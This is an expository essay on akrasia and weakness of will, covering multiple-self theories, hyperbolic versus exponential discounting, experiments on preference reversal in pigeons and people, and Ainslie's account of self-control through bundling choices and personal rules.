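# Akrasia as inner conflict: multiple-self models and what they suggest about brain-like learners

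## What is akrasia, and why divide the self to explain it?

Akrasia is intentionally doing one thing while judging that another would be better. The word is Greek for a lack of mastery, and English-speaking philosophers also call it incontinence or weakness of will. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists study much the same behaviour as a failure of self-control. Many of their theories are multiple-self models, which treat the person as two or more parts with different preferences and explain the lapse as one part's preference prevailing. A part can be an earlier self, a brain system or a craving, and calling any of these an agent in its own right is a further claim.

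Suppose Ruth decides at breakfast not to drink that evening, because she has an early meeting and sleeps badly after wine. At eight a friend opens a bottle and she has two glasses. Nobody forced her and she knew what was in the glass, so she drank freely and intentionally. She acted akratically if, while pouring, she still thought she would do better to leave the wine. If the sight of the bottle persuaded her that one evening would not matter, she changed her mind, which may be foolish but is a different failing. The philosopher Alfred Mele, whose definition Tappolet quotes in *Self-control and Akrasia*, requires the agent to consciously hold the contrary judgement at the time of acting.

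According to Tappolet, most contemporary philosophers accept that akrasia happens. The description contains no obvious contradiction, and people hold one another responsible for akratic acts, which would be unfair if irresistible urges caused them all. J. L. Austin gives the example of a man at a college dinner who takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each guest. He may be going against his principles, but he does it calmly and doesn't wolf the ice cream down.

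### Davidson's puzzle

If akrasia is so familiar, why has anyone thought it impossible? Donald Davidson gave the modern answer in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), the paper around which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) organises much of the later debate. He set out three claims, each of which looks true:

- If a person wants to do x more than y, and believes herself free to do either, then she will do x if she does either of them intentionally.
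- If a person judges that it would be better to do x than y, then she wants to do x more than y.
- People sometimes act akratically.

Ruth judges that leaving the wine would be better, so by these principles she wants to leave it more than she wants to drink it. She also believes she is free to do either, so if she does either intentionally, she leaves it. But she drinks it intentionally.

R. M. Hare denied that akrasia happens. He held that sincerely judging "I ought to leave this" includes telling oneself to leave it, and that a person who sincerely accepts that command obeys it if she can. On this view, Ruth either could not help herself or was only repeating what other people think she ought to do. Some lapses surely fit one of these descriptions, but it is hard to believe that all of them do. The opposite solution is to deny that judging an act best involves wanting to do it. Hare saw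 that thinking an act best and not doing it would then be no odder than noticing the roundest stone on a beach and picking up another.

Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. To judge that leaving the wine is better, "all things considered", is to judge that one's reasons, taken together, favour leaving it. One can make this relative judgement without yet making the flat judgement "leaving it is better". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a detective who sees that the evidence, on balance, points to Colonel Mustard but has not concluded that Mustard did it. On Davidson's account, only the flat judgement brings wanting and action with it. Ruth makes the relative judgement but not the flat one, so she drinks without contradicting herself. She is still irrational, because she violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, that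 one should do what one judges best on all the relevant reasons available.

Most of Davidson's successors think his account leaves out the plainest cases. In Michael Bratman's example, Sam is deep in a bottle of wine the night before an early start. A friend points out that his reasons for abstaining are clearly stronger, and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. He doesn't seem to be still weighing the evidence. Davidson has to say that Sam never reached the flat judgement that abstaining is best, and the only evidence for this is that Sam drank.

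Any theory in which akrasia is always appetite beating reason covers only some cases. In one of Davidson's examples, a tired man in bed remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He reasons that his teeth are strong, one night won't matter, and getting up will spoil his sleep. He judges that he would do better to stay in bed, but a sense of duty makes him get up and brush them. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he fails to do it out of friendship, which is a far better guide than his judgement.

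### Plato's argument for parts

The oldest reply to the puzzle is from Socrates, who holds in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is available continues with a worse one. People who seem to do so have misjudged which course is better. Aristotle objected that this contradicts how things appear, but he came close to Socrates' view himself. He thought the akratic person has the knowledge but is not using it, like a drunk man reciting verses without taking them in. He also considered akrasia a character trait that is better than vice, because the akratic person knows what is right, but worse than *enkrateia*, the self-control of someone who feels the same temptations and resists them.

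Socrates is also the speaker in Plato's *The Republic*, but in its fourth book he argues in the opposite direction. His argument starts from the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same part of itself and in relation to the same object. When an archer seems to push and pull his bow at once, one hand pushes and the other pulls. When a thirsty man is unwilling to drink, something in his soul urges him to drink and something else forbids it, so his soul must have at least two parts, which Plato calls appetite and reason. The story of Leontius adds a third, spirit, the seat of anger and shame. Leontius passes some corpses near the public executioner and wants to look, but he feels disgust and covers his face. At last he runs up to them and curses his own eyes as he lets them look. *Agency in Plato's Republic* treats the passage as the dialogue's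 strongest specific evidence for akrasia in the strict sense.

Plato's argument may not prove as much as he needs. Someone can be attracted to a job by its pay and put off by its hours, but we wouldn't conclude that she has two souls. She has one mind and is weighing two considerations. To infer separate parts from opposed motives, one has to show that something more than weighing is going on.

Davidson made a related objection to picturing akrasia as a fight between reason and passion. On this picture, the person's act is the outcome of a fight she can't influence, and the picture leaves out her weighing of reasons. Adding a third part, the Will, to judge between the two restores the weighing but also the puzzle, because we must then explain how the Will can judge in favor of one side and act for the other. Every multiple-self model faces this test, because if its parts are as complicated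 as the person, it only moves the question from the person to her parts.

Davidson nevertheless divided the mind in a later essay, "Paradoxes of Irrationality", though for a quite different reason from Plato's. In akrasia, a desire causes something without being a good reason for it, which is common between two people. Suppose a man grows a flower because he wants his neighbour to come into his garden, and she comes in to see the flower. His wish caused her visit but was not her reason for it. Davidson thought that if the same thing happens within one mind, there must be some boundary between the cause and its effect. According to *Davidson on Actions*, a dissertation that defends his view, this partition explains how a mind can be inconsistent when attitudes otherwise depend on their logical links to one another. A part in this sense is little more than a coherent cluster of beliefs and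 desires.

Other accounts explain akrasia without dividing the self. Bromhall (2018), in *Embodied Akrasia*, draws on William James's psychology to describe akrasia as a failed attempt to act against a settled habit. *Making Sense of Akrasia* treats it as a kind of skilled, unreflective action, intentional in the way that picking up a child with outstretched arms is. On either view, habit or skill can explain why Ruth reaches for the glass, without a second self that wants the drink.

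### Judgements and resolutions

Ruth acted against her judgement and also broke a resolution she had made at breakfast. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that only the second failure is weakness of will. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he considers a man who accepts every argument for giving up meat but keeps eating it. The man is weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and gives in each time to a rare steak. If he has never intended to stop and cheerfully admits the inconsistency, he is akratic but not weak-willed, though something is still wrong with him.

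Holton defines a resolution as an intention meant partly to withstand desires that the person expects to have later. Weakness of will, on his account, is unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those desires. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and drinks after one is not weak-willed, because her change of mind is reasonable.

Holton first claimed that this was also what ordinary speakers mean by the phrase. May and Holton (2012), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, call that claim rash but maintain that the two failures are distinct, though they usually occur together. The distinction matters for theories of inner conflict because a theory can explain one failure well and the other badly. Akrasia is a conflict at a single moment between what a person judges and what she does, while a broken resolution is a conflict between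 different moments.

### Dividing by time, by system and by motive

If we divide a person by time, Ruth at breakfast and Ruth at eight are two choosers who share a body. They disagree because the wine seems to be worth more when it is near. The usual proposal is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value rises very steeply as it gets close. This explains why resolutions fail, and why Ruth might sensibly pour the wine down the sink before she leaves for work. It explains strict akrasia less well. At eight only the evening Ruth is present, and she prefers the wine, so there is no other self to judge that she shouldn't drink it. Tappolet accordingly lists George Ainslie, the psychiatrist who did most to develop this approach, among those who describe such cases as a change of mind.

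Dividing the self into systems places the conflict within a single moment. Two or more processes run at once, perhaps a quick one that responds to the open bottle and a slower one that maintains the plan, and behaviour follows whichever prevails. In Tamar Schapiro's philosophical version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, each person has an "inner animal" that already feels like doing things, and the weak-willed person gives up her role as the one who decides. A theory of this kind explains Ruth's conflict that evening, but it has more trouble with the man who gets up to brush his teeth, because his impulse is the prudent one.

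Dividing the self by motive instead may give a dozen parts. Ruth wants the taste, her friend's company, a good night's sleep, and to be someone who keeps her word to herself. None of these motives is her true self, and any of them may support her judgement or oppose it. This makes the toothbrusher and Huckleberry Finn easy to explain. The danger is that a theorist can explain any behaviour by adding another motive.

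### A chooser who never changes her plan

To see what conflict adds, we first need a model of a chooser without it. Economists usually start from steady, or exponential, discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value for every unit of delay. The formula is V = A × d^D, where A is what the reward is worth on arrival, D is the delay, and d is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose the wine is worth 10 to Ruth at eight in the evening, a clear head is worth 12 at eight the next morning, and d is 0.95 for each twelve hours. In the evening she compares 10 with 11.4 and leaves the wine. At breakfast, twelve hours earlier, both values are 5 per cent smaller, 9.5 against 10.83, and she makes the same choice. The extra delay reduces both values by the same proportion, so it cannot change their ranking. A very impatient Ruth, with d at 0.7, compares 10 with 8.4 in the evening and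 drinks. She is imprudent but breaks no resolution, because at breakfast she already planned to drink.

The guarantee holds only if a steady discounter learns nothing new and the rewards keep their value. If an open bottle makes wine worth 15 to Ruth, she will drink it, however steadily she discounts.

Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence and a leading account of how animals learn, describes how a chooser might acquire such figures. A *reward* is a number that the learner receives after an action, measuring how good the immediate result was. A *value estimate* is the learner's current prediction of the total future reward from a situation or an action, with later reward discounted, normally at a steady rate. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each situation.

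A learner in Ruth's position starts out knowing nothing about mornings. Drinking brings 10 at once, abstaining brings nothing at once, and its estimate for a clear morning is 0, so it drinks, but occasionally tries abstaining. Each time it wakes with a clear head, it receives 12 and moves its estimate halfway towards 12, to 6, then 9, then 10.5, then 11.25. Discounted by 0.95, the fourth estimate makes abstaining worth about 10.7. That is more than 10, so the learner switches to abstaining. It has changed its behaviour completely without any struggle, because one set of estimates drove its choices throughout. In *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, the philosopher Julia Haas proposes replacing the everyday notion of desire with reward and value in discussions of akrasia. One attraction of this proposal is that reward and predicted value can differ, as they do here for the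 first three mornings, when the learner receives 12 but its estimate still makes abstaining worth less than 10.

### Unified maximisers and coalitions

A unified maximiser is a chooser whose actions all serve one ranking of outcomes. The ranking is complete (any two outcomes can be compared), consistent (it never runs in a circle) and stable (it does not change over time). Such a chooser keeps its plans until it learns something new. It gains nothing by removing one of its own future options, unless other people would react to the removal, so it will not pay for a lock on the drinks cupboard to stop itself drinking. When it acts badly by its own standards, the cause is ignorance or a slip, much as Socrates thought.

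A coalition is a chooser made up of lasting parts that have their own goals and compete or bargain for influence over action. Its choices should change when something strengthens one part relative to the others, such as the time of day, hunger or the sight of a bottle. It may benefit from limiting its own future options. It may also settle on compromises that no single part would have chosen, such as drinking wine only on Saturdays.

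In practice the two are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Someone who thinks Ruth has a unified self can say that she has always preferred wine to a clear head when the bottle is open, and a clear head to wine when it is shut. With enough such conditions, one ranking can fit any behaviour. But if that were her ranking, she would expect at breakfast to drink wine that evening, and she would be content with that. If she instead empties the bottle into the sink, she is acting against a preference she knows she will have, which a single stable ranking does not explain.

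Finding many motives in a person, or many reward signals in a brain, is not enough to show a coalition. Suppose that Ruth has a dozen motives, each with a fixed weight. Adding up the weighted motives gives one score for every outcome, so she behaves exactly like a unified maximiser. For her to be a coalition, the weights have to shift with circumstances, or the parts have to do something to protect their share.

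## Do people reverse their preferences as a reward draws near?

The economist Robert Strotz wrote in 1956 about changes of preference like the one Ruth expects between breakfast and evening. *Specious Reward* (Ainslie, 1975) reports his suggestion that people are born with a tendency to discount rewards quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Ainslie proposed a more definite curve, drawn from experiments on pigeons.

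### From the matching law to a discount curve

In Richard Herrnstein's 1961 experiments, a pigeon could peck either of two keys, each of which released grain for the first peck after an unpredictable interval. The birds divided their pecks in proportion to the grain they got from each key, so a key that delivered grain twice as often got twice as many pecks. Psychologists call this the matching law. Pecking was also proportional to the size of the deliveries, and in 1967 Chung and Herrnstein found that it was inversely proportional to the delay between the successful peck and the grain. If one key's grain came after two seconds and the other's after four, the quicker key got twice as many pecks.

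Ainslie (2015) describes how he got from there to a theory of impulsive choice. Suppose a bird's relative pecking shows what each reward is worth to it. Then a reward of size A after a delay D should be worth A/D, and the same rule should govern a single choice between two rewards. This takes an extra assumption, because the matching law describes how an animal spreads its pecks over a long session, and in a single choice there is nothing to spread. Nor can A/D be quite right, since dividing by a delay of zero makes any immediate reward infinitely valuable. The formula that most researchers use, which comes from the psychologist James Mazur (1987), solves this by adding 1 to the denominator:

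V = A/(1 + kD)

Here V is the reward's present value and k measures impatience. A reward available now is worth A. If k is 0.5 per day, the same reward is worth half of A at a delay of two days and a third of A at four days.

Suppose a person with this k can have 50 on a certain day or 100 three days later. The table shows how much she values each reward as the day approaches, with the 50 first. It also shows the values for two other kinds of discounter.

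| Days until the 50 is due | Hyperbolic (k = 0.5) | Exponential (d = 0.9) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.5, δ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 against 13.3 | 17.4 against 25.4 | 22.6 against 43.9 |
| 4 | 16.7 against 22.2 | 32.8 against 47.8 | 24.0 against 46.6 |
| 1 | 33.3 against 33.3 | 45.0 against 65.6 | 24.8 against 48.0 |
| 0 | 50 against 40 | 50 against 72.9 | 50 against 48.5 |

Ten days before the 50 is due, the hyperbolic discounter prefers the 100. One day before, she values the two rewards equally, and from then on she prefers the 50. The 100 always comes three days after the 50. Ten days ahead, choosing the 100 only lengthens the wait from ten days to thirteen, but on the day the 50 is due, it means waiting three days instead of none.

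Hyperbolic discounters do not reverse on every pair of rewards. If a is the smaller reward, A the larger and L the lag between them, the switch comes aL/(A − a) − 1/k days before the smaller reward is due. In the example this is 3 − 2, or one day. If k were 0.3, the answer would be negative, so she would never switch. Even on the day the smaller reward was due, she would choose the 100, because it would still be worth 52.6 to her, more than the smaller reward. So a person who never reverses in an experiment may still be a hyperbolic discounter, which makes the theory hard to test without first measuring each person's k.

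An exponential discounter who applies the same rate to both rewards never changes which one they prefer. In every row of the table, the 100 is worth about 1.46 times as much to them as the 50. But people often discount small sums more steeply than large ones. If the 50 and the 100 have different rates, that ratio changes as the day approaches, and an exponential discounter can reverse their preference too. *In search of the preference reversal zone* (Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill, 2022) builds this exception into its test.

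### The quasi-hyperbolic shortcut

Economists mostly use a simpler formula, which David Laibson made popular in the 1990s. A reward of size A is worth A if it is available now and β × δ^D × A after a delay of D, where δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor and β is a number between 0 and 1 that lowers the value of every delayed reward. This extra weight on the present is called present bias. In the table's last column, the person prefers the 100 by a wide margin until the day she can have the 50 at once, when she switches.

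In the hyperbolic formula, impatience fades gradually with delay, so a reversal can happen well before either reward is available. The quasi-hyperbolic formula puts all the extra impatience into one step between now and later, and discounts every later period at the same steady rate. The size of that step, set by β, also limits which immediate rewards a person will choose. A β of 0.5 is extreme. With a β of 0.9 and almost no steady discounting, a person takes 50 now only if the later reward is less than about 56.

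Ainslie (2012) argues in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* that the shortcut fails to explain some real cases. Some people prefer $50 in one year to $100 in three years but do not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. None of these rewards is immediate, so β discounts all four equally and cannot explain the change. He also thinks the hyperbola's long, shallow tail explains why bundling, his term for choosing for a whole series of occasions at once, makes people more patient.

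### Pigeons that give up an option

Pigeons reverse their preferences as the curve predicts. Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, offered them two seconds of access to grain at once or four seconds of access after a four-second delay. The birds always took the small, immediate reward. The experimenters then added an earlier choice between two options. After a wait of T seconds, one option led to the same pair of rewards and the other led only to the large, delayed reward. When T was short, the birds chose the option that led to both rewards, then took the small one. When T was long enough, they chose the option that led only to the large reward.

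Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six hungry pigeons a choice between two seconds of grain after a delay of D and four seconds of grain after D plus four seconds. Every trial lasted a minute, so choosing the earlier reward didn't bring the next trial sooner. Over 320 sessions in 11 months, they varied D from near zero to 12 seconds. All six birds preferred the small reward when D was 0.01 seconds, and all six had switched to the large one by the time D reached 8 seconds. The simple A/D rule predicts a switch at 4 seconds. When D returned to 0.01 seconds, four birds went back to the small reward and two kept choosing the large one. A fixed discount curve predicts that all six would go back, so the two that didn't had perhaps learned something during the long delays that the curve doesn't account for.

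A peck in this experiment was final, so no bird planned one thing and then did another. *Impulse control in pigeons* (Ainslie, 1974) reports the closest thing to Ruth's conflict. A pigeon got a small amount of food at once if it pecked a key, and a larger amount later if it held off. Most birds pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then lit a key of a different colour earlier in the trial, and pecking that key prevented the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten birds pecked it consistently, and the other seven never learned to. The three stopped when the early key no longer had this effect, so they weren't pecking it for its colour. Three birds are little evidence for a theory of willpower, but they gave up an option they would otherwise have taken, which a chooser with one stable ranking has no reason to do.

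### People who choose between dates

Most experiments ask people on a single day to choose between rewards at different delays. Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994) used hypothetical money. In one of their comparisons, described by Collins in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, people chose between $20 now and $50 in three months, and then between $20 in a week and $50 in three months and a week. Adding the same delay to both sums led people who had chosen the smaller one to switch to the larger. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, varied the delays in a similar way, and 34 of their 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the delays to both got shorter.

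Keren and Roelofsma (1995) also found a large effect when they offered people a choice between a smaller sum and a larger one four weeks later. When the smaller sum was 26 weeks away, 37 per cent chose it, but 82 per cent did when they could have it at once. The effect is weaker over very short periods, at least for money. According to Ainslie, people did not reverse their preferences when experimenters handed out small sums during a session, though they did when the reward was relief from a loud noise.

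These results alone don't show that almost everyone reverses, because choosing differently for a near pair of rewards than for a distant pair on the same day is not the same as changing one's mind.

### Asking the same person twice

Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, distinguish cross-sectional tests, which compare near and distant pairs of rewards on one day, from longitudinal tests, which ask a person to choose in advance and again when the smaller reward is due. Only a longitudinal test can show that somebody abandoned a plan. They give the example of a teenage boy who wants to buy a present for his girlfriend's birthday in three weeks. He may prefer $100 now to $110 in four weeks, because the larger sum would arrive after her birthday. If the same two sums are due in 26 and 30 weeks, he may as well wait for the larger one. He looks like a hyperbolic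 discounter, but his preferences are consistent, and after 26 weeks he will still want to wait.

Doubt about payment can have the same effect. Suppose money today comes as cash and money on any later date comes as a post-dated cheque, which might bounce. Someone who takes $100 in cash over a cheque for $110 can still reasonably choose a $110 cheque over a $100 cheque.

In the earliest longitudinal study with people, Ainslie and Haendel (1983) asked 23 patients in a substance-abuse programme to choose between a sum on Friday and a sum 25 per cent larger on the following Monday. When Friday came, the patients could choose again, and the most common change was from the larger sum to the smaller. A weakness of the study is that patients who knew their first choice was not binding had little reason to think hard about it. Sayman and Onculer (2009) ran almost the same test on 38 business students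 and found that most shifts were towards the larger, later sum. Read and colleagues suspect that talk among the participants influenced the results in both groups, since recovering addicts would probably give each other different advice than students of negotiation would.

Read and colleagues ran experiments by email with people who answered alone and had no reason to expect a second choice. In their second study, as described by the British Psychological Society, 201 people in the United States chose between $20 in three weeks and $21 in five weeks. Three weeks later they chose again, now between $20 at once and $21 in two weeks. The researchers slept in shifts to send the vouchers promptly. As many people became more patient as became less patient, and slightly fewer chose the $20 when it was immediate than when it was three weeks away.

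We would expect equal movement in both directions if people were nearly indifferent between $20 and $21 and answered a little randomly each time. In that case, many of the shifts may not be changes of preference. Hyperbolic discounting predicts more impatient shifts than patient ones, which the study did not find. This result does not rule out strong temptation in other settings, since an extra dollar is a small reward for waiting two weeks.

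Yoram Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) combined the two kinds of test by asking the same people about near and distant rewards on one day and again later. At least half kept to their earlier choices. Among those who didn't, about half had shown no present bias on a single day, since they had made the same choice for the near pair and the distant pair. The closeness of the reward doesn't seem to explain why these people changed their minds.

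One rival explanation is that people learn. Researchers often cite a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski as evidence of hyperbolic discounting. It found that many women who had decided against anaesthesia in childbirth changed their minds once labour became painful. But Read and colleagues point out that nearly all the women who switched were having their first child. Women who had given birth before mostly kept to their decision, so the first-time mothers who switched had probably underestimated the pain.

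### Snacks and chores

Money may be a poor way to test for temptation, because people don't have to spend it when they receive it. Someone who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates, then spend it when she likes. *Present-Bias and Time-Inconsistency I* (Crawford, 2015) adds that people may not trust a promise of later payment, and that a second $50 may matter less to them than the first. If these factors drive people's answers, tests with money could show present bias where there is none, or miss it where it exists.

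Tests with things people consume straight away give stronger results. In a study that Crawford describes, very thirsty people could have juice now or twice as much in five minutes, and 60 per cent took it now. When both amounts were delayed by another twenty minutes, only 30 per cent chose the smaller one. In another study, people chose a film from a list that included light comedies and serious dramas. For that night, 66 per cent chose something light, but only 37 per cent did so for the following Tuesday and 29 per cent for the Tuesday after that.

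Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked people to choose a snack for a day one week ahead, either fruit or junk food such as chocolate or beer nuts, and let them choose again on the day. Most people planned to eat fruit and then took the junk food, and hardly anyone switched in the other direction. This is a real reversal of the kind that Ruth fears, but the study does not show that a hyperbolic curve caused it. As Read and colleagues point out, the hyperbolic explanation assumes that junk food gives more pleasure now and fruit more benefit later. Without that assumption, we could explain a man who always books a Thai restaurant and ends up at a Greek one by saying that he discounts hyperbolically, which would tell us nothing.

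*Working over Time* (Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, 2015) compared people's choices about money and unpleasant work. People decided how much of a tedious task to do on each of two dates, first in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived. Their choices about money were almost consistent over time, but they showed considerably more present bias about work, putting off more of it when they chose again. Those who put work off in this way were also more likely to want a binding commitment.

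*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer, 2021) combines 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used a similar method. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, and the kind of reward explained more of the variation than any other factor. There was some sign that researchers had selectively reported stronger effects, and correcting for this narrowed the gap between money and other rewards. The difference between money and chores is therefore probably real but smaller than the published averages suggest.

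Behaviour outside the laboratory fits a modest present bias. Crawford cites Jesse Shapiro's study of American households on food stamps, in which people ate 10 to 15 per cent fewer calories by the end of the month than at its start. A steady discounter would need to value food a year away at 23 per cent of food today to behave like this. The quasi-hyperbolic formula explains the drop with a β of 0.91 and no steady discounting.

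### Are people just bad at the sums?

The hyperbolic curve may come from the difficulty of the question rather than from temptation. To value $100 due in two years, people have to apply a discount repeatedly, and few do this accurately. Someone who only half does the calculation might take too much off for a delay of one month and too little for thirty. Her answers, when plotted, would fall steeply and then flatten, much like a hyperbola, even if she wanted to discount exponentially.

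Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea (2023) tested this idea in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*. They gave people problems in which a payment arrived immediately but shrank by a fixed proportion a number of times. People undervalued and overvalued these payments in nearly the same pattern as delayed ones, although there was nothing to be impatient about. The pattern was stronger among people who were unsure of their answers or answered inconsistently, and it grew when the experimenters made the problems harder.

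This is a serious challenge to the evidence from hypothetical money, which consists of answers to this sort of question. On his website, Picoeconomics, Ainslie replies to older explanations that attribute the pattern to how experimenters frame the question. He thinks those effects are too small to reverse a preference. That doesn't answer Enke and his colleagues, who reproduced most of the curve in choices that involved no delay. The pigeon experiments are a better defence. Pigeons may misjudge long waits in some other way, but they show that a steep curve can arise without arithmetic. The snack and juice results are also hard to attribute to arithmetic, since choosing between chocolate and an apple requires no calculation.

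Ainslie defines an error as a preference that a person gives up after thinking about it. Hyperbolic discounting that comes from bad arithmetic is an error by this definition, and it gives no reason to believe in two selves with different preferences, since one person could have simply worked out her preferences badly. But a dieter who eats the chocolate may know exactly what she is doing.

### How often do real reversals happen?

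Glautier and colleagues came closest to testing whether the curve can predict who will reverse and when. In a preregistered study, they first estimated each person's discount rates from 160 questions about hypothetical sums of up to £1,000. They then wrote new questions for each person, for which the formulas predicted that the person would always take the larger sum, always take the smaller one, or reverse. Data from 107 people gave little evidence that either the hyperbolic or the exponential model could predict where a reversal would occur. The hyperbolic model predicted somewhat better, but the exponential model generally fitted the answers better, unlike in many earlier studies. Glautier and colleagues also describe a study by Kable and Glimcher (2010), who added a 60-day delay to both rewards. Even on the choices where the hyperbolic formula predicted a reversal, most people did not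 change, and those who did were as likely to switch in one direction as the other.

How often people reverse their preferences depends on what is on offer. With money, cross-sectional tests often find that most people choose differently between near rewards than between distant ones. But when researchers follow the same people over time, about half or more keep to their plans, and careful studies find that changes towards impatience are no more common than changes towards patience. In one longitudinal study of snacks, a majority of people reversed, nearly all towards the immediate pleasure. With tedious work, preferences do shift, but moderately. Ruth's wine is much more like a snack than like money, so she may be right to pour it away. But the claim that everyone discounts everything hyperbolically, and is therefore a series of disagreeing selves, goes well beyond what the experiments have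 found.

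## How could successive selves bargain their way to self-control?

Ruth can pour her own wine down the sink at breakfast, but not a friend's bottle or a bar's stock. On most evenings she has to refuse a drink that is in front of her, at the hour when she wants it most. George Ainslie calls his theory of how people manage this picoeconomics, because it applies the economics of markets and bargaining at a scale smaller than one person. He starts from the hyperbolic curve, so the doubts about how widely that curve holds also apply to his theory. But his argument would also work with other curves that fall steeply at short delays and flatten out at long ones.

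### A marketplace instead of a king

Most theories picture the self as a hierarchy, with an ego that commands obedient muscles and organs. Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, replaces this with a marketplace, in which a person has to sell her current plans to her later selves. Behaviours compete for reward, which he defines as anything that makes the preceding behaviour more likely to happen again. An interest is the set of behaviours and strategies that one kind of reward has shaped.

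Ruth's interest in wine is therefore a set of things she has learned to do that tend to end in wine, such as dropping in on a certain friend at eight or remembering that tomorrow's meeting isn't very important, rather than a separate person inside her. It survives because she sometimes gets the wine. Her interest in clear mornings survives in the same way, and both last as long as each is sometimes rewarded.

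In a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, the philosopher Dion Scott-Kakures illustrates the conflict between successive selves with the journals of the novelist John Cheever. Cheever woke at three in the morning full of remorse and disgusted by drink, and at noon he reached for the whiskey. Ainslie calls the relation between such states limited warfare. The two selves disagree about the whiskey, but both want Cheever to write well. At noon, however, he discounts the value of the evening's work.

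At dawn, Cheever can still influence what he will do at noon. Scott-Kakures lists four tactics from the book: arranging outside constraints, steering one's attention, managing one's emotions early, and making personal rules. As an outside constraint, a spendthrift might hand his wife his wallet before they go shopping. A smoker might tell everyone she has quit, so that smoking again would be humiliating, though she may then start taking long drives alone in the country to smoke. Constraints like these are often unavailable or too burdensome, but people can use personal rules anywhere.

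### Why four choices are easier than one

The person in the earlier example discounts hyperbolically with k at 0.5 per day and can have 50 today or 100 in three days. The 100 is worth only 40 to her now, so she takes the 50. Suppose the same choice will come up four times, ten days apart, and she must choose today to take either the 50 every time or the 100 every time. The table gives present values for her and for an exponential discounter who also values the first 100 at 40, which requires a daily discount factor of about 0.74.

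| Choice due in | Hyperbolic: the 50 | Hyperbolic: the 100 | Exponential: the 50 | Exponential: the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 50.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 10 days | 8.3 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 days | 4.5 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30 days | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All four | 66.0 | 67.0 | 52.5 | 42.0 |

With all four choices bundled, the hyperbolic discounter prefers the 100s, which have a total discounted value of 67.0 against 66.0 for the 50s. On the first choice the 100 is worth 10 less than the 50, but on the other three it is worth 5.0, 3.5 and 2.6 more, about 11 in total. With only three choices bundled, the discounter would still prefer the 50s, by 62.9 to 61.3.

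Bundling does not change an exponential discounter's choice. Exponential discounting keeps the two values in a fixed ratio, here four fifths in every row, so the totals have the same ratio however many rows are summed.

Bundling also works under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the economists' shortcut. With the earlier figures of 0.5 for β and 0.99 for δ, the 50 narrowly beats the 100 in a single choice, but when two choices are bundled, the 100s win by 92.4 to 72.6. A bundling experiment can therefore be evidence against steady discounting without showing that the curve is a hyperbola.

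### Just this once

Usually nothing forces her to treat all four choices alike, though the arithmetic so far assumes that something does. She can take the 50 today and plan to take the 100 on every later occasion, which is worth 77.0 to her, more than either bundle. Giving in now and resisting afterwards will always look best to her, including ten days later, when she next chooses.

What she should do today depends on what she expects of herself later:

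| | Later, she takes the 100s | Later, she takes the 50s |
|---|---|---|
| Today she takes the 100 | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| Today she takes the 50 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Whatever she does later, the 50 is worth 10 more to her today than the 100. Yet taking the 100 every time beats taking the 50 every time. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates. Here the players are the same woman on four different days. Ainslie thinks she escapes the dilemma by treating today's choice as a test case. If she gives in, she has reason to expect she will give in next time too, so the later 100s are at risk along with today's.

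This link must be strong for waiting to be worthwhile. Waiting today leaves her 10 worse off, and the later 100s are worth about 11 more to her than the later 50s, so she should wait only if doing so makes her later success about 90 percentage points more likely. If there were ten choices in the series, about 50 points would be enough. A person with a long future of similar temptations has more reason to hold out, but even she must believe that today's choice strongly affects her later ones.

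Ainslie demonstrated the logic to a conference audience with an imaginary game. He would go along the rows, and each person would say "cooperate" or "defect". A defector would win a euro for herself, while a cooperator would win ten cents for everybody, herself included. He would stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people had played. A player who wants only money gives up 90 cents by cooperating, so she gains only if her example persuades more than nine later players to cooperate. She can't talk to them, so she can influence them only by adding her choice to the record they will look at when their turn comes.

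He draws another illustration from a 1999 paper he wrote with John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, refusing the cigarette seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, smoking this one seems harmless. Each case corresponds to a column of the table above, and indulgence wins in both. Refusing is worth the effort only while her future is in doubt, which suggests that she values the refusal as a precedent.

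### Personal rules and what they cost

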